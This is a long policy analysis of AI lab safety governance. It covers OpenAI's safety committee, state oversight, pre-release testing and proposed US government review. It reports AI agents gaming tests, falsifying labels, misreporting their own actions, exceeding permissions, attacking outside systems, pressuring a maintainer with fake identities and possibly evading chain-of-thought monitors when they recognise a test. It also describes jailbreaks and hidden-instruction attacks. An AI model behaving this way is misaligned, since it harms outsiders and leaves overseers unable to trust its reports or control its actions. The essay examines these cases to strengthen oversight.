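The states can enforce these terms because OpenAI still has a charity at the top. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the charity's beneficiaries, described in the state's announcement as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state. Not For Private Gain argues that either attorney general could intervene if the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. Disputes over the California memorandum go to a San Francisco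 court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Anthropic's trust has no public enforcer of this kind.

California officials can also meet Foundation directors twice a year and senior company staff every quarter. OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. The state may hire experts to review any such change at the Foundation's expense.

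The notice rule covers only corporate changes. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to warn the state before releasing a model or to report an escaped agent, and it lists no penalties. An attorney general would have to find out about a model they considered dangerous, then persuade OpenAI or a judge to act. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that California announced a subpoena on 30 September, after the Hugging Face incident. The state sued on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. A state can bring such claims even against a company that no charity controls.

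Delaware and California both wanted a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. Christiano announced that he was joining that board. If he stays off the company's board, he meets Delaware's condition, which counts any two such directors. He may not meet California's, because its memorandum asks for at least one "current" Foundation director, and he was not one in October 2025. California may well not object, since a new outsider is probably more independent than a director who gives up one of two seats.

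### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned five days later, after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then a director, later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year. Two other former directors testified that they had raised concerns about safety processes, Courthouse News reported. All three gave evidence in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, in which a jury sided with the company, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

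The board had the legal authority to remove the chief executive but could not keep him out. A lab is worth very little without its researchers, so a board that loses the staff's support has to give way, whatever its powers under the charter. A better prepared board that gave the staff a fuller explanation might have held out. But future directors will remember how this attempt ended, and some may hesitate to try again.

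Halting a release is easier than dismissing a chief executive, because the staff keep their jobs and their leader. OpenAI formed the safety committee in May 2024, after the failed attempt to dismiss Altman, who left the committee later that year. The committee could probably delay one model for a month without a staff revolt. A long series of halts would be harder, because many employees own shares and would lose money if rivals pulled ahead. The employees who resist could include the people the committee relies on for information.

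### The dispute over the preparedness team

For some years a dedicated preparedness team worked out whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and how to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a report for The Next Web. The spokesperson said the team still existed, and that the research leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

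Both accounts say that senior staff now handle different risks separately, but they disagree about whether those staff still form a team. Constantin's original article, published before OpenAI had been asked for comment, said that nobody appeared to have lost a job but that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI's reply partly answers that criticism, since one executive receives all the findings.

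Specialists may well do better work alongside researchers in their own field, but nobody may look for dangerous combinations, such as a model that is fairly good at both hacking and improving its own training. If all the findings pass through Jain, the committee's view of the risks depends heavily on what one company executive chooses to pass on.

Neither OpenAI nor the reporters who covered the change said whether the committee approved it or knew about it beforehand. The committee's approval right might cover such a reorganisation, but the contract that sets out that right is unpublished. Management may therefore be able to reorganise the staff who find dangers without asking the committee that is supposed to act on those dangers.

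### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of whether it follows people's wishes. GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe.

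Jain said a model that constantly stops to ask permission is annoying and gets little done, while one that pushes through every obstacle may do things nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its permissions, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

The public record does not show whether the committee or management made this decision. CBS News and the accounts of the Journal's report attribute it to the company. Beaumont's Associated Press story, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, traces it to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. None of these reports mentions the committee, although TechCrunch had reported earlier in September that the committee has the final say on releases. TechCrunch also reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on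 the recent safety incidents and that OpenAI had not answered a question about his views.

Management may have dropped the model before the committee had to vote. Alternatively, the committee may have refused it or asked questions that led management to give up. I suspect management acted first, because Jain explained the decision by citing the company's own standards, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to mention its independent committee if it had been involved.

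Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that no private company should make such a choice alone.

The episode shows that OpenAI will give up a launch for safety reasons, even the day before its annual developer conference. It shows much less about the committee, whose purpose is to order a halt when management doesn't want one. If management and its safety staff already agreed that the model was not ready, the committee didn't have to overrule anyone.

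### What outsiders can learn from a confidential committee

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its work (*Who is Zico Kolter?*, The Independent). Six months later, when he was required to answer under oath, he testified that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and that its requests for information had slowed releases on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

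Before that testimony, outsiders could not tell whether the committee was vigilant or passive, because it would have been silent either way. The two formal delays are evidence of vigilance, but Kolter did not give the details needed to judge how strong that evidence is. A three-month delay over a model's ability to help make weapons would be much stronger evidence than a two-day delay over missing paperwork. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

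Some confidentiality is justified because staff may speak more frankly in private and a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But OpenAI doesn't need to hide how often the committee has delayed a model, or for how long, for either reason. The public learned even the number of delays only because a co-founder sued.

### Google, Meta and xAI

No charity controls Google, Meta or xAI, so the attorneys general have no charitable mission to enforce there. Special shares give the founders of Google and Meta most of the votes. Musk controls SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026. These companies' boards can refuse a release, as any company's board can, but no agreement with a state reserves that power for a safety committee or requires directors to ignore profit when using it.

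The leaders of all three companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that promises "robust internal controls", but it is voluntary. Jackson thinks companies trailing the frontier have especially strong incentives to rush out their models. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, had criticised the company's safety processes. Under questioning at the Musk trial, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach was better than xAI's, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

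### What the committee would need

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any dedicated staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Yet the Foundation can already demand the company's staff and technology free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree about what it reasonably needs. Borrowed employees would eventually return to the managers they had checked, so the committee would do better to hire some staff of its own. In March, the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year, and a dozen engineers would cost a tiny fraction of that.

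Those engineers would need to hear about serious incidents directly. OpenAI could require its on-call staff to tell the committee within a day whenever an agent gets out of a sandbox. A group of part-time directors could not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face once it began, but it could have delayed the restart of cyber tests that came before the attack. If restarting those tests had required the committee's agreement, someone outside management would have had a reason to ask what the agents had been doing. To enforce such a rule, the committee would need explicit power to halt tests, training and internal deployment.

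The committee's members also need protection from people who might resent their decisions. OpenAI could require that a majority of them serve only on the Foundation's board, and it could promise the attorneys general the same advance notice before removing a member that it gives before changing the committee's authority. The directors could still replace a member who was doing the job badly, but they would have to explain why first.

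OpenAI already has to publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain proposes that this report also cover when and how the safety committee has used its powers. It could list each delay, its length, the general reason for it and whether management objected, with a few months' lag to protect sensitive details. For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI would have to disclose only whether the committee voted.

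## How a model is tested before release and what tests can miss

A safety committee can halt a dangerous release only if someone finds the danger first, and labs look for danger mainly by testing. They give a model hundreds or thousands of tasks, record what it can do and how it behaves, and compare the results with thresholds they set beforehand. Outside groups repeat part of this work, including METR, which also investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models by voluntary agreement with the labs. These tests find many problems, but a model can pass them and still be dangerous.

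### GPT-6 Astra, from first access to release

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is an unusually full record of one such evaluation. (A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.)

The version of a model that customers use refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters called classifiers block others. Testing only that version would show how well the safeguards work, but not what the model could do if someone got around them. So OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, a version of Astra that does not refuse biology requests, as well as versions with safeguards. Testers also want to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. When METR (2026) tested the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided unedited chains of thought, a version without guardrails, a setup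 guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

Capability tests measure what the model can do. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra attack the official release, which it broke into after another 12 hours. The operating system took less than 12 hours. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, gave Astra 226 tasks on real software and hardware. The company planted no flaws and prescribed no route of attack, according to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest.

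OpenAI's rules class a model as Critical for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI took the more cautious view and concluded that Astra qualified. This required some judgment, because the successes OpenAI describes in detail are against one browser and one operating system, and Irregular saw none against fully hardened targets.

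Behaviour tests check what a model does when it has a chance to break the rules. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI added honeypots to some of the hardest hacking tasks. Each honeypot was a tempting target that the agent had no permission to attack. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. AISI built a simulation in which an agent faces a hard hacking challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nothing could reach a real system. Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI told it more explicitly that the internet was off limits, that fell to 2 of 500 runs.

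These two tests gave conflicting results on whether Astra was an improvement. Astra looked much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's honeypots, but AISI concluded in its 28 September report that Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A lab that had run only one of these tests could have reached either conclusion in good faith, depending on which one it ran.

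OpenAI's staff then wrote a confidential report on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on it, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections against misuse and automatic monitoring of customers' agents. It published AISI's results in the system card, but the outside testers had no say in the decision. OpenAI could keep confidential information, and any conclusions that relied on it, out of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, as it could in the later Hugging Face investigation. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but that nobody should mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

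### How scoring can change the result

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards the runs with cheating, the estimate rises to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts cheating as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR does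 not consider any of these estimates robust.

Neither score is clearly right. A customer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. But that lower score may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly, and finding a hidden answer can take considerable hacking skill. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but because its main test no longer gave a reliable score, it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in every one of its hacking evaluations.

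Refusals can also make a test understate what a model knows. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The threshold was 80%, the score of a panel of experts. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is sensible if the aim is to avoid missing a danger.

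### How many runs are enough?

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks, by running seven models through them a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

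Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If this is the true rate and the runs are independent, each run has a 91.8% chance of looking clean. A tester who stopped at 20 runs would then have about an 18% chance (0.918^20) of seeing nothing wrong. It takes about 35 runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

The 8.2% is an average over models with very different rates. Nine of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times. One involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI ran 35 times, and none involved the other five models. The table shows how much the rate matters. Its last row comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo had Astra label data in a simulated research project and counted the runs in which Astra falsified labels.

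| Behaviour and model | Runs with the behaviour | Chance that 20 runs miss it | Chance that 300 runs miss it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsanctioned action, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| Unsanctioned action, all seven models | 10 of 122 (8.2%) | 18% | Under 0.1% |
| Unsanctioned action, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (2.9%) | 56% | Under 0.1% |
| False labels, GPT-6 Astra | 17 of 10,000 (0.17%) | 97% | 60% |

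GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsified labels and might have concluded that the problem was gone.

A test with no failures sets only an upper limit on the failure rate. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, 300 independent runs will miss it about 5% of the time, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of runs. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Even a rate that low can matter, because people could give a popular model millions of tasks in a day.

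These calculations assume that test runs are independent, but often they aren't. In AISI's July runs, one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Errors in some prompts also led agents to believe the task had no permitted solution, which probably pushed several of them towards the same misconduct. Repeating tasks can also reduce the information a test provides. If a model always behaves the same way on a given task, 10 runs on each of 30 tasks provide only 30 useful observations. A test with no failures would then be consistent with a failure rate of up to nearly 10%, rather than 1%.

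A larger problem is that no test is a random sample of real use. AISI had switched off the classifiers, turned on internet access and chosen a very hard task, so its 8.2% is a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer's agent will misbehave. Attackers aren't a random sample either, because they try many approaches and repeat the one that works. In another test, the security company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that Astra had to read, and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time.

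OpenAI tried to make its testing more like real use by replaying 54,218 tasks that its own engineers had given to earlier models. Astra continued each task from a fixed point, while another AI model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as getting round access controls without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The sample is large enough to detect rare behaviour, but OpenAI warns that results from these internal tasks are a weaker guide to what outside customers will see.

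### When a model recognises the test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual or hide what it can do. Apollo found that Astra's chain of thought mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% of samples at one effort setting and 51% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Tests are also hard to disguise: when AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox in April, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff despite precautions.

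Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's simulated internet was fake, and sometimes spotted real errors in it. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are fake, the 12% overstates the danger. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card, but noted that in earlier incidents, models from other labs had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then acted against real targets.

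METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating partly reassuring, because the model cheated openly and OpenAI caught and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection. Less than three months later, OpenAI released Astra, which misbehaved much less in OpenAI's tests.

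OpenAI thinks Astra really is better aligned. It built some of the tests after training had finished, so Astra could not have practised on them. It also excluded every replayed task in which either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in the rest. But this only excludes tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion. Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than its predecessor's did, and Astra can do more without a chain of thought. AISI found that, with no written reasoning, Astra could solve half of the competition maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol the figure was 3.6 minutes.

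The monitor in OpenAI's replay relied on the chain of thought, so some of the apparent improvement may be misbehaviour it could no longer detect. The honeypot result is harder to dismiss, because an attack on a honeypot is visible in the agent's actions. On balance, the evidence suggests that Astra improved, but by less than the number of flags implies. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing cannot settle such questions, because a tester would need deep access to the lab's internal systems to learn whether training had taught a model to behave or to avoid being caught.

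### Abilities that appear later

A model can also fail a capability test because of what researchers call weak elicitation, meaning that the tester did not bring out its full ability. Astra took 29 hours to break into the browser for the first time, so it would have failed a test with a one-day limit. AISI has found that raising the limits on computing power changes both the measured ability of agents and how fast frontier models appear to improve. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound and says that better prompts, more training or longer runs could bring out more ability.

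Tests can also overstate a model's ability. Astra got a perfect score on a test made from 41 known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspects that some of them were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different one.

A lab may also change the model or its surroundings after the test. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra. On 29 September, 26 days after the release, OpenAI added a system card section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works around the clock will meet situations that never arise in a set of separate coding tasks. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, made this argument about an earlier generation of models in *Why we should regulate AI before development*. It noted that new tools could give a model dangerous abilities, and that researchers had removed a model's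 safety training for as little as $200. Retesting after every change would be impractical, but a lab could retest whenever it gives a model new tools, much more time to work or wider permissions.

### Harm before release

Tests can themselves cause harm. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned activity on 25 July. Its security staff noticed on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and ended every run within an hour. OpenAI (2026) says AISI told it about the incident on 3 August. In a separate test at Irregular, a configuration error gave OpenAI's models internet access they were not supposed to have. A made-up target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the site, apparently because it treated the site as part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)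 reported that the two testers disclosed these incidents on the same day.

A check at release comes too late for accidents like these, as it would have for the Hugging Face attack, and too late for internal deployment, the setting that OpenAI's replay imitated. In one case from the replay, Astra took a password-like token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although the user had asked only for help with duplicate notifications. CFG also points to the risk of theft, since a model that a lab judges too dangerous to release is still stored on the lab's computers.

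OpenAI now has its own checks at this earlier stage. Staff can't use an Astra-class model as a coding agent until it passes a set of alignment tests, and deployment is limited at first. The company encrypts saved copies of the model and monitors every use of it with tools. In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. These checks restrain the company, but OpenAI writes the tests, grades them and can change them. An outside tester could confirm the results before the model goes to the whole staff.

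Labs can reasonably object to a long delay at this point because they learn about a model by using it. OpenAI says that using Astra internally shaped the safeguards it gave to customers. A short outside review followed by use in a small, closely watched group would preserve most of that benefit. CFG wants governments to act earlier still, by deciding which systems are too risky to build and demanding evidence of safety before training begins. This would cover accidents during training, which a check before internal deployment misses. But regulators would have to judge an untrained model by its planned size and design, and could easily block harmless projects while allowing dangerous ones.

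### What tests still catch

Tests work best on dangers that people already know to look for. AISI based its simulation on attacks that agents had recently made on real software projects, and found that Astra would do the same. It also showed that a clearer instruction made the behaviour about 30 times rarer, a finding that any company using such agents can apply. Capability tests led OpenAI to class Astra as Critical and strengthen its safeguards before release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did poorly in later tests. The hacking tests also helped outsiders, because Astra found unknown flaws in real software and OpenAI reported them to its maintainers.

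Tests also create records. A lab that has published a rate of misbehaviour will find it hard to claim later that it had no warning. Outsiders can compare the next model with the last one and see when the lab revises what it published. For example, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests six days after releasing Astra, and later fixed some health scores that a configuration error had distorted.

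Testers tend to design tests around the last incident, and the next one may look different. A failed test is therefore a much stronger reason to stop a release than a passed test is to go ahead with it.

### Time, access, staff and secure facilities

Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its chain of thought for only two of them. AISI ran out of time to test how well monitors could catch Astra's misbehaviour on long tasks. Such deadlines suit a lab that has already chosen a launch date, but testers need many runs to find rare behaviour and long runs for difficult attacks. If each of 30,000 runs lasted 12 hours, they would take about 41 years of agent time. Testers can run thousands of agents at once, but only if someone gives them the computing power.

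Testers also need consistent access. Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of an older model. In some of its work, AISI received summaries of Astra's reasoning instead of the full text, and in long hacking runs up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

Qualified staff are scarce. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. She proposes a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding from governments and philanthropy. Testers would then depend less on the labs' money, though they would still need the labs to hand over the models.

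Secure facilities may be the most urgent need, now that testers have caused incidents of their own. OpenAI planned to review how it agrees with testers on isolation, password handling, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. AISI is adding monitoring that can block an agent while it runs. It is also adding checks that each task has a permitted solution. In July it had left internet access open because real attackers have it and agents needed to download tools, so cutting access completely would make such tests less realistic. Finer network controls, which AISI already used in all its other evaluations, can let an agent download a tool without letting it contact strangers.

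## Government review as a condition of release

The outside testers who examined GPT-6 Astra had no power to block its release. Under a compulsory review, a lab could not release a model until a government had examined it. As of early December 2026, the United States had no law requiring this. But in June its Commerce Department had used export rules to force two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days, and in November two members of Congress introduced a bill to create a regular process.

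The designers of a review must decide which models it covers, who tests them, how long the tests may take and what standard a model has to meet. They must also decide who can block a release and what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. These choices depend on one another. If a reviewer has 60 days but too few staff, it will often be late, and more releases will then depend on the rule for missed deadlines than on the standard.

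### Voluntary testing by the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. By May 2026 it had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 2024 and gave the government access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier lab. CAISI can tell a lab what it found, but the agreements give it no power to stop a release.

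The White House began to consider a firmer form of review that spring, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find security flaws in almost all websites. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) described a plan based on Britain's approach, in which officials would check new releases against safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted labs to pass a review before they could win government contracts. Its proposal covered companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Losing contracts would hurt a lab but would not stop it from releasing a dangerous model.

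President Trump chose a voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. Under Section 3(c), the scheme cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or preclearance.

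The threshold is based only on hacking ability, so the order does not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is mediocre at hacking. The order also gives officials a way to recognise a powerful model, but sets no standard for how safe the model must be before customers can use it.

Officials had until 1 August to work out the details, which the White House then kept secret. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying what three sources told Axios, reported that the framework covers closed models and exempts open-source ones. Models under review are kept in secure environments, and the lab's employees face limits on using them during the 30 days. If that is right, the framework restricts internal deployment, which most proposals for release reviews do not address. But outsiders cannot tell how strict the limits are, and a lab can decline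 to take part.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, restricting Fable 5, which it had just released to the public, and Mythos 5, a stronger version. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

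Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that the US government had taken part in testing Fable's safeguards before the launch. Officials therefore had a chance to object earlier, but the voluntary process never required them to approve or reject the release.

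Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Amazon and other companies had warned the government about jailbreaks. American officials were also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. An export restriction makes sense for the worry about China but not for jailbreaks, since an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could. The restriction dealt with the jailbreak only because Anthropic had to cut off its American customers too.

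The legal basis was new in several ways. Commerce regularly sends companies private "is-informed" letters, telling them they need a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) gives the usual example of sales of chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China. Lutnick's letter applied to all foreigners, wherever they were. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against helping the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, as opposed to its code or its weights (the numbers that training produces). It also treated remote use of the model as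 an export, although it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Congress was still considering a bill to grant power over remote access.

Section 3(c) of Trump's order did not prevent any of this, because it states only that the order's own scheme does not authorise licensing. A later section preserves whatever powers agencies already had.

The two sides then negotiated almost daily. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Dario Amodei kept out of the way to reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols and standards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that he did not elaborate.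 That day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, confirmed to Congress in July that no other department had reviewed the letter and said that the law did not require it, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he denied that the decision rested on a phone call. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the office that does such assessments. If CAISI's work did support the order, labs have learned that the government may use what they share in voluntary testing to shut down their products, and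 some may share less next time.

The episode proves that the US government can stop a running product within hours, which none of the bodies inside the labs has shown it can do. Commerce's spokesman also had good reason to praise the speed of the settlement. But the government has not published its evidence about the jailbreak, and Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to call the problem minor, so outsiders cannot judge whether the shutdown was justified. Other labs could not learn from the shutdown what would get their own models blocked. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing in part that Commerce exceeded its authority.

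Export law is also poorly suited to most of the dangers described so far, because it governs who receives a technology. It gives Commerce little power over a model that misbehaves inside the lab that built it. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants it to come from a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

For now, the threat of another letter backs the voluntary scheme. Kessler told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order. For a lab that takes this seriously, the review is close to compulsory, but it has no published standard and no deadline that binds the government.

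### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to the government technology outlet MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and to information about its training, safety tests and planned uses, before releasing the model or deploying a version it has substantially modified. The NSA would test for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this and could take 30 more.

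A lab could then generally deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations, so the NSA could in effect block a release. But if the government didn't finish its review in time, the lab could go ahead.

This default protects labs from a reviewer who blocks a model by never deciding, but it also means an overworked NSA would let dangerous models through. The NSA's workload depends heavily on what counts as a substantial modification. If five labs each submitted four models a year and every review took the full 60 days, the NSA would have about three reviews under way at any time (20 × 60 / 365). If the rules also covered weekly updates, the labs would submit 260 versions a year, and the NSA would have about 43 reviews under way.

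A lab could also exploit the deadline by handing over its documents slowly. American merger law addresses this problem by starting the second waiting period only after the merging companies have supplied the extra information an agency asked for.

A reviewer with enough computing power can do a good deal of testing in 60 days. Ruling out a one-in-10,000 behaviour requires 30,000 clean runs. At 12 hours each, these would take 250 agents the full 60 days, or 500 agents 30 days.

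The bill's list of risks is incomplete. A review limited to hacking and weapons might have approved GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because it was dishonest and exceeded its permissions. The bill also applies only at release, so it would probably not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. He is probably right about the clearances, because the NSA knows about attacks and foreign targets that no private company can discuss. But Congress has rejected or ignored similar ideas before. The Senate's *Preserving American Dominance* bill of 2024 would have created an AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department, but it lapsed. A milder bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would write voluntary testing agreements into law and leave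 release decisions to the labs.

### Europe's powers and Hassabis's proposal

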